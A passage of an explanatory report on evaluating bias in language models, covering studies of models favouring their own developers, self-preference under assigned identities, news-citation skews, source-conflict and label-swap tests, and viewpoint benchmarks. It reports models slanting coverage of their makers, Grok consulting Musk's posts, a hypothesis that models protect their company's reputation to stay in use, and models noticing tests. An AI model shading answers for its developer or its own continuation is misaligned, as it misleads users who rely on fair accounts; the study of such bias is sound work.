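Comparing only the scores for Acme's stories would give a slightly different answer, 0.62 − 0.55 = 0.07, because it doesn't account for Acme's model being a little harsher than its rivals about everyone else.

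Finke and Casper make a similar adjustment for all the models and stories at once. Their statistical model treats each score as a sum:

score = overall average + model + story + judge + template + partiality × (½ or −½) + error

The "model" term allows for a model that describes every company gently, and the "story" term allows for a scandal that looks bad whichever model describes it. The next two terms allow for strict judges and for prompts that invite criticism. The last factor is ½ when a story is about the model's own company and −½ when it isn't, so the two cases differ by the partiality.

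To test whether chance could produce the results, the researchers first fitted the formula without the partiality term. They then shuffled the remaining errors a million times among answers that shared a template, a model company and a judge company, recalculating the partiality each time. For xAI, DeepSeek and Anthropic, the real figure was at the very edge of the range of shuffled figures, and OpenAI's was almost as extreme. The researchers also corrected for having tested seven companies, since more tests mean more chances of a false positive.

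| Company | Partiality | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | 0.148 | 0.135 to 0.161 |
| DeepSeek | 0.082 | 0.065 to 0.099 |
| Anthropic | 0.047 | 0.031 to 0.064 |
| OpenAI | 0.036 | 0.023 to 0.048 |
| Alibaba | 0.004 | −0.015 to 0.022 |
| Meta | −0.003 | −0.017 to 0.012 |
| Google | −0.011 | −0.025 to 0.002 |

The possible range is −1 to 1, so xAI's 0.148 corresponds to about 0.6 points on the judges' scale of 1 to 5, and OpenAI's 0.036 to about 0.14. A user reading one answer from an OpenAI model could not notice the effect. There is no evidence of partiality for Alibaba, Meta or Google, and their intervals are narrow enough to rule out anything close to xAI's figure on these prompts.

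The published excerpts also show why pronouns are a poor guide. In response to a story about Grok consulting Elon Musk's posts before answering a political question, Grok 4.3 advised the user to change nothing and wrote of xAI, "Their transparency and speed of response are net positive signals". Because it called its own developer "their", the codes for "we" would not have applied. The excerpt isn't typical, since Finke and Casper chose the most unusually favourable answer from each company's newest model.

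Several checks support the result. The judges didn't favour their own companies. A model may doubt news it has never seen, but adjusting for whether a story appeared after the model's training data ended hardly changed the figures. A keyword search suggested that Anthropic's models questioned whether a story was genuine in 22% of answers about Anthropic and 9% of answers about other companies.

The weakest part of the study is the choice of stories for the Chinese companies. The automated search found only ten about DeepSeek and two about Alibaba, and the researchers added 15 by hand. A different selection could change the figures for these two companies more than the narrow intervals suggest.

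The partiality score is also relative to rival models, and it doesn't establish which model is right. In another excerpt, GPT-5.5 told a user that a post about an OpenAI model's errors didn't contain enough evidence for its headline. That may have been true, in which case the fault would lie with the models that accepted the headline, or with GPT-5.5 for being less careful about other companies. Checking each answer's factual claims separately would help distinguish these cases.

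Evaluators could use the same calculation for governments. They would collect negative stories about China, the United States and several other countries, and ask models from each country to discuss every story. The test would include stories about American conduct, which CAISI's comparison lacks. If Chinese models were gentler than other models about China, and American models were gentler about the United States, both would get a positive score.

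### Why a model might favour its developer

Finke and Casper suggest three possible causes, more than one of which may apply. A company may have trained or instructed its model to protect the company's reputation. It may have produced the effect by accident, for example by training the model on documents in which employees speak well of their employer. Or the model may have developed the goal of protecting the company's reputation on its own, because a company with a good reputation is more likely to keep the model in use.

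For the first cause, they cite the document in which Anthropic sets out how Claude should behave. In it, Anthropic tells Claude to be cautious about causing the company legal, financial or reputational harm. This is weak evidence, because the passage concerns harm from Claude's own actions, and summarising a critical news story fairly would hardly qualify. A model might still apply the passage too broadly, which would be an example of the second cause. They mention another example of the second cause, OpenAI's instruction that its models consider the company's "broader goals of benefiting humanity" when interpreting their principles.

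The experiment can't distinguish between these causes, but models from three companies showed no effect, which is evidence against the idea that any capable model will come to defend its maker. The accidental explanation requires the fewest assumptions, but it doesn't obviously explain why xAI's figure is four times OpenAI's.

Each of the four companies' newest model was its least partial, or tied for least. For example, partiality fell from 0.133 in DeepSeek's V3.2 to 0.048 in the later V4 Pro. Developers may be reducing the problem, or newer models may be better at recognising tests. In at least 23 answers, two Claude models mentioned that the user might be testing them, usually to see whether they would believe an invented story.

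The same two Claude models sometimes disclosed that Anthropic had made them and told users to treat their analysis with appropriate scepticism. No other model did this. The disclosure gives users a reason to check the analysis, though it doesn't remove the slant.

### Giving a model a false identity

*Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji, 2025) tested whether such a preference depends on which model a system takes itself to be. The main task gives a model two names, such as "OpenAI" and "Google", and a list of words such as "wonderful" and "terrible". The model has to write one of the names beside each word. The score is the share of words it assigns in favour of one name, so 0.5 means no preference.

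On the public ChatGPT website, GPT-4o strongly favoured "GPT" over "Gemini" (0.98). Through the API, the preference disappeared (0.53). The researchers suspected that this was because the website's system prompt told the model it was ChatGPT. When they gave the API version the same information, the preference returned (0.94).

They then told models that they were a competitor's product and repeated the task with the names of the companies.

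| Model and preference | Told its true identity | Told it was the competitor's model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o: OpenAI over Google | 0.98 | 0.10 |
| GPT-4o: OpenAI over Anthropic | 0.91 | 0.08 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash: Google over OpenAI | 0.85 | 0.44 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash: Google over Anthropic | 0.74 | 0.13 |

The preference reversed in all four cases, though 0.44 is close to neutral. Models even favoured "Ramp AI", an invented company, after being told they were its fictional model, Kingo. They can't have learned that preference from text about the company.

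The effect on chief executives was weaker. Gemini preferred Google's Sundar Pichai to OpenAI's Sam Altman under either identity (0.96 and 0.95). GPT-4o also preferred Pichai, even under its real identity as ChatGPT, but its preference was stronger under the Gemini identity.

To test whether word associations carry over into decisions, Lehr and colleagues also asked for ratings of a job candidate, a security product and a medical chatbot. GPT-4o gave a candidate who praised GPT and dismissed Gemini 5.17 out of 7, compared with 4.98 for one who did the opposite. When it identified as Gemini, the pro-GPT candidate got 5.05 and the pro-Gemini candidate 5.12. The ratings favoured the model that the rater identified as in 20 of 24 comparisons, though mostly by less than a quarter of a point. A difference that small could still determine which of two otherwise equal candidates is chosen.

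A model told "You are ChatGPT" may favour ChatGPT only because it is playing a part. Adding an instruction to be neutral and unbiased reduced the preference only slightly or not at all. Telling a model "You are not ChatGPT" didn't produce a preference for ChatGPT, so mentioning the name wasn't enough to cause it. Neither result fully rules out role-play, since a model could keep playing the part and ignore the request for neutrality. Whether it is role-play hardly matters to a company using a model to choose between suppliers, because the ratings change either way.

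GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash are now old, so the size of the effect is weak evidence about current models. The method would still help explain the corporate loyalty results. An evaluator could repeat Finke and Casper's test with three system prompts and see which pattern appears.

| System prompt | If partiality follows the stated identity | If partiality comes from what the model learned about the company |
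|---|---|---|
| No identity | Little or no partiality | Favours its real developer |
| True identity | Favours its real developer | Favours its real developer |
| A rival's identity | Favours the rival | Favours its real developer |

A mixture of the two patterns is also possible. If partiality follows the stated identity, a test through an API without a system prompt will underestimate the partiality that users of the finished product see, and any operator could redirect it by changing one line of the system prompt.

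## Measuring which sources a model treats as authoritative

A model can also favour its developer by treating the company as an authority. In July 2025, users of xAI's Grok 4 noticed that it sometimes searched for posts by Elon Musk, the company's founder, before giving an opinion on a contested subject such as the Israeli–Palestinian conflict. In a statement on X, xAI said that when users asked "What do you think?", the model reasoned that an AI has no opinion but, because xAI had made it, looked up what the company or Musk had said in order to match them. xAI said it had changed the system prompt in response.

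xAI's account describes an accident, and it fits the finding by Lehr and colleagues that models favour whichever company they take to be their maker. Users could discover the behaviour only because Grok displayed its searches. An answer based on Musk's posts need not link to them, so evaluators should save a model's search queries as well as its citations.

Treating a source as authoritative can mean at least three different things, and each needs its own test.

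| Measure | What it records | How to apply it to Musk's posts |
|---|---|---|
| Citation | Which sources an answer links to | Count the answers that link to his posts |
| Conflict | Whose claim an answer repeats when its sources disagree | Supply a post by Musk and a newspaper article that give different figures |
| Label | Whether the answer changes when only the source's name changes | Supply the same post under Musk's name and under a stranger's |

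Counting a model's citations and checking which source it follows when sources disagree can give different results. A model might cite a newspaper in most of its answers because the search engine keeps returning it, but repeat the government's figure whenever the two conflict.

### Counting citations

Yang (2025), in *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, analysed 366,087 links from 12 search models from OpenAI, Google and Perplexity. The links came from a website where people ask their own questions and compare two AI answers. About 9% led to news outlets. Yang gave the outlets political scores from −1 to +1, based on whether registered Democrats or registered Republicans shared their links on Twitter, and treated scores below −0.33 as left-leaning and above +0.33 as right-leaning. A separate quality score combined ratings from NewsGuard, similar organisations and researchers.

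| Company | Left-leaning | Centre | Right-leaning | High quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 14.5% | 85.2% | 0.3% | 96.2% |
| Google | 26.3% | 72.8% | 0.8% | 92.2% |
| Perplexity | 23.6% | 75.2% | 1.2% | 89.7% |

(The paper's text gives the centre figures for Google and Perplexity the other way round, but then neither row adds up to 100%.)

Yang describes a "pronounced liberal bias" and notes that left-leaning and centre outlets together make up more than 98% of the citations. That total is weak evidence of such a bias, since most of those citations are to centre outlets. Reuters and the Associated Press alone account for 35% of OpenAI's news citations. The near absence of right-leaning outlets is more striking. Perplexity's models cite left-leaning outlets about 20 times as often as right-leaning ones, and OpenAI's almost 50 times as often, although OpenAI's models cite the left least.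 Most of the questions were about subjects such as technology, sports and entertainment, so the figures don't show what the models cite when someone asks about politics.

In Iceland, an audit found a lean in the other direction. Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services*, tested a University of Iceland service that answers questions about the European Union. Iceland had scheduled a referendum for August 29, 2026 on whether to resume membership talks, and the researchers wanted to check the service before its relaunch. A Gemini model with web search answered 287 questions. They matched 153 of its references to nine Icelandic news outlets and used a national survey to calculate each outlet's skew:

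skew = share of its audience on the right − share of its audience on the left

The 153 references averaged +0.17, compared with about zero for the whole population. The model never cited RÚV, Iceland's public broadcaster and most widely used news source.

Both results disappeared when the researchers put the same questions to the same model but had it return its citations as a structured list instead of writing them out at the end of its answer. The skew was −0.01, and RÚV received 50 citations. The two runs were a few days apart and used nearly the same prompt. An auditor who saw only one run would have reported either that the service leans right and ignores the public broadcaster, or that it is balanced and cites the broadcaster regularly.

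The researchers also tested whether a system prompt can steer the choice of sources. Adding a list of trusted websites to the prompt raised the share of citations to those sites from 12% to 21%. RÚV got 50 citations both with and without the list.

Partisan websites that imitate local newspapers are a harder case, because their names don't reveal who runs them. The Alaska Navigator, for example, belongs to a Republican-aligned group. NewsGuard's analysts asked seven chatbots questions about elections and published the results in Politico in September 2026. According to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026), 48.2% of the 168 answers cited at least one such site, and only one answer identified a site as partisan. In 7.7% of the answers, a partisan site was the only source named in the text.

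ChatGPT cited these sites most often (70.8%) and Grok least often (29.2%). The percentages are consistent with 24 answers per chatbot, which would mean 17 answers for ChatGPT and seven for Grok. If so, most chatbots are one or two answers away from the next in the ranking, and the order in the middle means little. The prompts also involved 12 particular sites, six from each side, and the rate for ordinary election questions may be much lower. NewsGuard also has a commercial interest, because it sells a browser extension that adds source ratings to chatbot answers. But the finding about missing disclosures doesn't depend on its ratings, because a reader can see whether an answer mentions a site's politics.

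### Comparing citations with what was available

Left-leaning lookalikes appeared in 36.3% of the answers in NewsGuard's audit and right-leaning ones in 11.9%. NewsGuard noted that the progressive networks had published far more during that period. A search would probably have found more of their pages, so the difference doesn't necessarily mean that the chatbots preferred the left.

A skew in citations can arise because one side publishes more, because its pages rank higher in search results, because its pages are more reliable, or because the model prefers them. An evaluator who can save every page that the search returned can separate the model's selection from the supply. In this invented example, the model chooses from two groups of pages:

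| | Left-leaning | Right-leaning |
|---|---|---|
| Pages the search returned | 400 | 100 |
| Pages the answers cited | 80 | 20 |
| Share cited | 20% | 20% |

Four-fifths of the citations go to left-leaning pages, but the model cites the same share of the pages retrieved from each group. If it had cited 95 left-leaning pages and five right-leaning ones, the rates would be about 24% and 5%, and the evaluator would have to ask whether reliability explained the difference. Even equal rates don't completely rule out bias, because the model usually writes the search query, and a search for Musk's posts will return mostly Musk's posts.

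When the returned pages aren't available, ordinary search results for the same question are a useful substitute. In *The Rise of AI Search*, Aral, Li and Zuo (2026) ran 12,000 queries in 2024 and again in 2025, and compared the sources in Google's AI Overviews with those in its traditional results. The AI answers cited fewer left-leaning sources and more centrist, right-leaning and low-credibility ones. Google's AI answers could therefore lean left by Yang's count and still be to the right of the search results below them. This is only a possibility, because the two studies used different Google products and different ratings.

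Forum AI tested chatbots' news answers for accuracy, bias and sourcing. It found that four chatbots cited state-controlled media, such as Russia's RT or China's Global Times, in 35% of their answers on foreign policy, according to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026). But NPR, in its test of foreign propaganda, found that AI answers cited state-controlled and state-aligned sites about as often as search engines linked to them. A citation also isn't always an endorsement, since the Global Times is a suitable source for showing Beijing's position.

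Two cases from the 2026 midterm elections show that the sources available online affect what chatbots cite but don't fully determine it. In the first, one person used AI to build a voter guide, the Ballot Brief, to influence chatbots. *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude* (Werdmuller, 2026) reports that the Washington Post found ChatGPT cited the guide in 22% of election answers and Microsoft's Copilot in 75%. Claude at first relied on established guides from nonprofit groups, but often linked to the Ballot Brief when the newspaper repeated its test. In the second case, *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (Huo, 2026) reports that ChatGPT's answers picked up a set of fake local news sites, while Google's products avoided promoting them. Both companies' products had access to the same sites, so the difference must come from how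 they rank, filter or select pages.

Some questions have a better reference point than the rest of the web, such as the state's election website for instructions on how to vote. States United, an American group that works on elections, examined nearly 1,000 answers about six states and found that ChatGPT mentioned the official site in 39.4% of answers and Google's AI in 55.6%. These figures are easier to interpret than a political skew because the right source is clear in advance.

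### Whose ratings?

An outlet's rating is also a reference point that reflects the people who made it. Yang's political scores reflect which American voters on Twitter share an outlet's links. On that scale, the Russian business site RBC, the Chinese portal Sina, Spain's El País and France's Le Monde lean left, and the Guardian is in the centre. A Russian or Spanish reader would hardly recognise these labels. The Icelandic survey covers few outlets, but it is a better guide for Icelandic users because it describes the outlets' home audiences.

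Ratings also leave out most of the web. News outlets made up only 2.1% of the 83,533 websites in Yang's data, and the political analysis excluded the rest, including the social media pages that received 10% of all links. The quality ratings covered 80.8% of news citations. All three "high quality" percentages are higher than that, so they must exclude unrated outlets. A new site that imitates a local newspaper could easily be unrated.

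A rating for a whole outlet can also be wrong about a particular page. In the Icelandic study, five social science students with a background in European affairs reviewed the service's sources and flagged at least one as untrustworthy or irrelevant in 65 of the 187 web-search answers they read. Some of the flagged sources were pages on Vísir, a mainstream news site that most Icelanders in the survey considered politically independent. The Vísir pages that the students called untrustworthy were all opinion pieces by members of the public.

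The students also scored the answers. Those with flagged sources read about as well as the others and were about as likely to address the question, so a judge who looks only at the prose will miss many weak sources. However, the flags are individual opinions. Two students independently flagged a source in the same answer only six times, too few to measure how well they agreed.

### How NewsBench scores sources

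Forum AI's own benchmark scores sources without using political ratings. In *NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a judge model extracts the sources from each answer and sorts them into six types. The examples here are invented.

| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Primary | A court ruling |
| Scholarly | A journal article |
| Think tank | A policy institute's report |
| Journalistic | A newspaper article |
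| Commercial content | A company's marketing page |
| Informal | A Reddit comment |

The judge also flags media organisations whose editorial independence is compromised by state control. It flags RT, China's CGTN and Xinhua, and Qatar's Al Jazeera, but not the BBC, NPR or Germany's Deutsche Welle, which the benchmark treats as state-funded but editorially independent. Government websites that publish official records are also exempt. An algorithm then turns the types and flags into a score from 0 to 100. Answers without citations get no score.

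Experts who applied the guidelines to new examples agreed well on the type of source (0.83) and less well on state control (0.69). The judge model closely matched the experts' final decisions on state control, with an F1 score of 0.95 (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms, and 1 is perfect). For source type, its F1 score averaged 0.75 across the six categories.

Wilde and colleagues tested four models in May 2026. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest average source score (81.5), followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro (78.8), GPT-5.5 (74.3) and Grok 4.3 (73.7). A higher source score didn't guarantee more accurate answers, since GPT-5.5 made far fewer false claims than Claude.

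The score doesn't measure balance. An answer that cites four newspapers from one side of a dispute could score as well as one that cites two from each. The state-control flag also depends on a judgement that others don't share. NewsBench counts Al Jazeera as state-controlled, but the ratings Yang used put it among the high-quality outlets. Both descriptions could be accurate, because a broadcaster can report carefully on most subjects and still avoid criticising the government that funds it. The exemption for official records depends on governments keeping honest ones. An evaluator should therefore publish the list of flagged outlets and recalculate the results without the disputed ones.

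### When two sources disagree

*Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested which source's claim 13 open-weight models repeat when sources contradict each other, which citation counts can't show. It used invented people, buildings and organisations so that the models couldn't know the right answer. Each test showed a model two tables that differed in one detail, such as a person's date of birth, and asked which version was correct. The models saw each of the 7,440 pairs in both orders.

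Each model answered once without source names and once with them. For each pair, the score is:

preference = probability of choosing version A with sources named − probability of choosing version A without them

Suppose a model chooses version A with a probability of 0.52 when neither table has a source. When A is attributed to a government agency and B to a social media user, the probability rises to 0.60. The preference for the government source is 0.60 − 0.52 = 0.08. Subtracting 0.52 corrects for the possibility that the model already found version A slightly more plausible.

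Overall, the models ranked government sources first, then newspapers, then private individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 models preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. They also favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers. When the researchers added "Can't be answered" as an option, most models still chose a version in most cases, although nothing in the tables could settle the question.

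Repetition reversed this order. When the social media user's table appeared twice and the government's once, all the models moved towards the social media version, by an average of 30 percentage points, even though both copies came from the same user. Naming two users above a single table moved them by only about six points. The models therefore responded much more to repeated text than to the number of people supporting a claim. Telling the models to consider credibility and ignore repetition helped, but usually didn't restore the original order. Further training combined with a similar instruction reduced the effect of repetition by almost 80% in the one small model the researchers retrained.

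This could matter when networks of partisan sites publish the same story under many local names, because several copies in a model's search results might outweigh a single official source. However, Schuster and colleagues gave the models the copies directly, and a search engine may remove duplicates first.

The models' preference for government sources can be reasonable, since a civil registry is usually a better source for a date of birth than an anonymous account. But the same preference would favour the official version of a protest in which police shot two farmers, where the government is a party to the dispute. The experiment can't show whether models would do this, because it used neutral facts and fictional agencies. It also tested older models, only in English, and didn't let them reason or write an answer.

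Using named governments would make the test more relevant to default perspective. An evaluator could invent a collision between two ships and attribute one account of it to Japan's coast guard and the other to China's. Swapping the names would show whether the model favours one country's agencies, and repeating the test in Japanese, Chinese and English would show whether that depends on the language of the question.

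Asking a model which source it finds more credible cannot replace these tests. Schuster and colleagues compared the models' stated judgements with their choices in 195 cases. In 38 of them, the model significantly favoured one source when asked and the other when it had to choose between conflicting claims.

### Changing only the label

A label test keeps the text the same and changes the name attached to it. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) applies this test to real news from AllSides, a website that collects left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning articles about the same event. For each of 3,855 events, 12 models had to choose one of three articles under several conditions.

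| Condition | What the model saw | What it helps to show |
|---|---|---|
| Source hidden | Titles and texts | Which articles the model chooses for their content |
| Source shown | The same, with the real outlets | How much the names change the choice |
| Sources swapped | The same, with two sides' outlets exchanged | Whether the choice follows the name or the text |
| "Do not be biased" | The real outlets and an instruction not to favour any | Whether a prompt removes the effect |

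Showing the models the outlets' names changed their choices substantially, and most models favoured left-leaning and centrist outlets. Much of this preference depended on the name, since right-leaning articles did better when their outlet's name was swapped for that of a left-leaning or centrist one. Testing only the real names could have led a researcher to conclude that the models disliked conservative arguments, when part of the effect came from the outlets' reputations. Telling the models not to be biased barely reduced the preference and sometimes increased it.

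A source's label can be useful evidence, so a model isn't necessarily biased if the label changes its choice. In another of the experiments, the models chose between equivalent research papers from different journals. They picked the New England Journal of Medicine 96% of the time for papers on health and 19% of the time for papers on computer vision, which is sensible. A preference for some newspapers over others could likewise reflect their records of accuracy. An evaluator could test this by comparing how models treat left- and right-leaning outlets with similar records, such as the same rate of corrected errors.

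A model's preference for a source also depends on how the source is labeled. GPT-4.1 Nano preferred the Associated Press's fact-checking service in 80% of comparisons when the label was its full name, but in only 53% when the label was its handle on X. Evaluators should use the form that the model would receive in practice, which for a search tool is often a web address. All the models in the study are now old, and several are small. However, the larger ones generally had stronger preferences, so there is little reason to assume that the effect has disappeared in current models.

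*Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (Germani and Spitale, 2025) varied the stated author's nationality instead of the outlet. Four models wrote 4,800 short statements on 24 controversial topics. The same models then rated their agreement with every statement under ten conditions, including no stated author, "a person", a person from China, France or the United States, and several AI models, for a total of 192,000 ratings.

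When no author was given, the models mostly agreed with the statements and with one another. Attributing a statement to a person from China lowered agreement in all four models. Agreement fell most in DeepSeek's model, by about 6 percentage points overall and 24 points on international relations. On international relations, it fell by 14 points in Grok 2 and by less than 3 in OpenAI's o3-mini.

Germani and Spitale's main example of what they call anti-Chinese bias is evidence of adherence to a government's position as much as of prejudice against a nationality. DeepSeek's model rated its agreement with a statement favouring Taiwan's independence at 85% when the author was described as "a person" and 0% when the author was "a person from China". Its stated reason was that a Chinese person should follow the One-China principle. The model applied Beijing's position as a rule for what Chinese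 people may say, and doesn't seem to have treated them as less credible. On the war in Gaza, the Chinese label slightly raised the same model's agreement.

Adding statements that support Beijing's position would help distinguish the two explanations. If the label "a person from China" lowered agreement with statements both for and against Taiwan's independence, the model would be giving less weight to Chinese authors in general. If it lowered agreement only with the statements for independence, the model would be responding to a mismatch between the statement and the position of the author's government.

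## Comparing default answers with answers from named viewpoints

When Germani and Spitale attributed a statement supporting Taiwan's independence to a Chinese author, DeepSeek's model switched to Beijing's position. The model could evidently produce more than one side's view, and a perspective-taking probe uses this ability. The evaluator asks a question without naming a viewpoint, asks it again from each of several named viewpoints, and checks which of those answers the default most resembles. If a model's default account of a border dispute is almost the same as the one it writes as country A's diplomat, and very different from the one it writes as country B's, the evaluator would conclude that the model speaks from country A's viewpoint by default.

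In this comparison, the model has to answer from the named viewpoint. Telling the model what the user believes is a different test, which measures how much the model mirrors the user's views.

Evaluators should publish the distance between the model's default answers and every viewpoint, not only the closest one, because some viewpoint will always be closest even if the default answers are far from all of them. They can represent each viewpoint with real people's survey answers, a text that argues for it, or the model's own answers when told to adopt it. The last option takes the least effort but is the least reliable.

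### Measuring the distance to survey answers

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023) introduced the best-known version of this comparison. Its dataset, OpinionQA, takes multiple-choice questions from American opinion polls and compares a model's answers with those of 60 demographic groups. For each question, the score is:

alignment = 1 − W / (N − 1)

N is the number of options, and W is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability has to move, and across how many options, to turn one set of answers into the other. The largest possible distance is N − 1, so the score runs from 0 (opposite ends of the scale) to 1 (identical answers).

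In this invented example, a model and two groups respond to the same statement:

| | Strongly agree | Agree | Disagree | Strongly disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Group A | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Group B | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

The easiest way to find W is to add up the gaps between the running totals, working from left to right. After each of the first three options, the model's totals are 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, and group A's are 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9. The gaps are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, so W is 0.6 and the alignment is 1 − 0.6/3 = 0.80. Group B's totals are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, which gives gaps of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4. W is 1.6, and the alignment is 1 − 1.6/3 = 0.47. On this question, the model's default is closer to group A.

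The evidence of a lean is the difference between a model's scores with the two groups, because a model can score high with a group without sharing its views. A model that chose among the four options at random would score 0.83 with both groups, which is higher than the first model's score with group A. The difference is zero for the random model and 0.33 for the first model.

In the original results, the scores of text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model since retired, ranged only from 0.66 to 0.72 across ideological groups, so its closest group led by a small margin. Asking models to answer as a member of a group brought them modestly closer to that group's real answers. The scoring formula is still in use, although the models are now obsolete. It needs fixed answer options, so it shares the usual weaknesses of questionnaires.

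Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia (2025) applied the same logic to countries in *Should LLMs be WEIRD?*, giving five models questions from the World Values Survey, which covers 66 countries. "WEIRD" stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic. GPT-3.5's answers were the closest to those of WEIRD countries, and the answers of BLOOM, a multilingual model, were the furthest away. But the less WEIRD models were also 2% to 4% more likely to give answers that conflicted with human rights charters. Some agreed, for instance, that a husband should always know where his wife is. Measuring a model's distance from a population can therefore show where its default lies, but not whether that default should change.

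### Rival accounts of the same event

Opinion polls rarely cover disputes such as who was to blame for the Korean War, so an evaluator can instead write out each country's account and ask the model to choose. Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues (2025) did this in *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* for 109 historical events involving the United States, Britain, China and the Soviet Union. They gave four models a neutral description of each event and two national accounts of it. The models could pick either account, call both equally correct or call both incorrect.

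Each model judged 14 events between the United States and China three times, with no labels showing which country each account came from. In a later run, the researchers labelled each account with the wrong country.

| Model | US account | Chinese account | Equally correct | Both incorrect | Both incorrect, labels swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 81% | 19% | 0% | 0% | 43% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 31% | 21% | 38% | 10% | 67% |
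| Llama 4 Maverick | 29% | 24% | 43% | 5% | 76% |
| GigaChat-Max | 71% | 14% | 14% | 0% | 14% |

A model's country of origin poorly predicted which account it chose. GigaChat, a Russian model, chose the American account almost as often as GPT-4o-mini did, while Llama, an American model, split its choices nearly evenly.

The researchers also told each model to answer as a Chinese patriot, from the Chinese perspective. All four then chose the Chinese account 93% to 100% of the time. GPT-4o-mini could therefore take the Chinese side when told to, so inability doesn't explain its default. The persona also affected its answers on disputes that didn't involve China, lowering its preference for the American account over the Soviet one from 76% to 40%. The experiment didn't include an American patriot, so although the results show that GPT-4o-mini's default answers were far from the Chinese patriot's,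 they can't show how close they were to an American patriot's.

Swapping the labels was meant to show whether models respond to a country's name or to the content of its account, much as swapping outlets' names does for news articles. Salnikov and colleagues suggest that models often rejected both accounts because the swap confused them, but a simpler explanation is that the swap made both accounts false. In their example about the Greek Civil War, the American account describes American help to the Greek government, and the Soviet account describes how the Soviet Union viewed this help. Each text misstates the other country's position, so "both incorrect" is a reasonable answer once the labels are swapped. The tables also don't specify whether "China" after the swap means the Chinese text or the Chinese label, which makes the other choices hard to interpret.

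The two Greek accounts differ in specificity as well as point of view. The American one names the Truman Doctrine, while the Soviet one refers to "certain Western powers". A model asked which position is correct might prefer the more specific text, regardless of whose view it presents. A better test would use accounts that match in length and detail and never name their own side.

Naming the countries correctly had a large effect too. GigaChat's preference for the American account fell from 71% to 14%, and it mostly rated the two accounts equally correct. The labels may have made its answers more cautious, or it may have been choosing the better-written text all along.

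The researchers report that translating the prompts made little difference, but this finding is weak because it rests on only 14 events. GPT-4o-mini chose the American account for 11 of them in English and eight in Chinese. If this difference is real, it is sizeable and would fit Ko's results on Taiwan.

### The same dispute in four formats

How an evaluator asks for a viewpoint can affect whether the model expresses one. *A Dual-Layered Evaluation of Geopolitical and Cultural Bias in LLMs* (Kim and Kim, 2025) tested five models on four East Asian disputes. Two were about islands that two countries claim, one was about Korean women whom Japan forced into sexual slavery during the Second World War, and one was about whether the ancient kingdom of Goguryeo belongs to Korean or Chinese history. The models were asked about each dispute in four formats and four languages, and people coded the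 answers.

The clearest results came from Bllossom, a small Korean model. These are its 12 answers per format on the three disputes that involve Korea:

| Format | Sided with Korea | Sided with China or Japan | Neutral or invalid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open question | 2 | 0 | 10 |
| "If you had to judge as a historian" | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| True or false | 8 | 3 | 1 |
| Choose a country | 11 | 1 | 0 |

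Only the open answers show Bllossom's default, and in those it mostly took no side. The other formats show which side it chooses when it has to pick one. The historian role is a persona, but it doesn't represent either country, so the study would have needed a Korean historian and a Japanese historian as references to find the nearest viewpoint.

The Chinese model, Qwen1.5 7B, was less partisan. On the two disputes that involve China, it sided with China in four of eight answers when answering as a historian and in five of eight when it had to choose a country.

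Kim and Kim also asked 70 factual questions about "your country", such as its name and dialling code. On these, the language of the question usually mattered more than the model's origin. When asked in Korean, the American model Llama 3 8B gave the Korean answer 43% of the time and the American one 16%. GPT-4 often replied that it was an AI and had no country, which was sensible because the question presupposes that it has one. Wang and Suresh's results on public rules and Lim and Röttger's on politics show the same contrast between facts and disputes. However, Kim and Kim's evidence for it comes from only four disputes and small, old models, with one answer per question. Their "invalid" label also combines balanced answers with refusals and irrelevant ones, so we can't tell from it how often Bllossom gave a fair account of both sides.

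### Whether a model can keep to one viewpoint

A role-based comparison also depends on the model keeping to its role. Suppose an evaluator asks for only the farmers' account of the shootings at the dam, and the model adds the police's account. A default answer that covers both sides will then look close to the farmers' view only because the answer given for the farmers also covers both.

PerspectiveBench, a benchmark from October 2026, measures this kind of failure. It tests whether a model can control its explanatory perspective but doesn't test default allegiance. *Beyond Factual Accuracy* (Kim and Kim, 2026, not the Kim and Kim of the East Asian study) defines a perspective as a way of explaining something, such as an economic or a military explanation of the fall of Rome. Both explanations can be true, and neither takes anyone's side.

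They built 1,024 questions from physics, biology and history textbooks. A question has about five valid lines of explanation on average, of which two fit the requested perspective and three don't. A judge model records which ones appear in the answer, and the benchmark calculates two scores:

inclusion = requested explanations given / requested explanations available

exclusion = requested explanations given / all explanations given

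The paper calls inclusion "recall" and exclusion "precision". If an answer gives both of the requested explanations and two of the others, its inclusion is 2/2 = 1 and its exclusion is 2/4 = 0.5. The overall score is their harmonic mean, which is 0.67 here and lies closer to the lower score.

Given only the question, the ten models scored between 29.6 and 46.9 out of 100 overall. An answer that ignored the requested perspective and gave every valid explanation would have scored 57.6. On the simplest questions, which have one-step explanations, most models included over 90% of what the question asked for, but only about half or less of what they wrote belonged to the requested perspective.

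The researchers then supplied ideal documents, which contained only facts from the requested perspective. On the single-step questions this hardly helped with exclusion. Qwen3 32B went from 46.7 to 46.9. Across all the questions, there was some improvement:

| Model | Exclusion, question only | Exclusion, ideal documents | Exclusion, ideal documents and an instruction to leave other perspectives out |
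|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 39.6 | 48.8 | 52.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 38.1 | 47.5 | 44.1 |
| Qwen3 32B | 39.9 | 47.0 | 45.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 38.5 | 46.2 | 45.4 |

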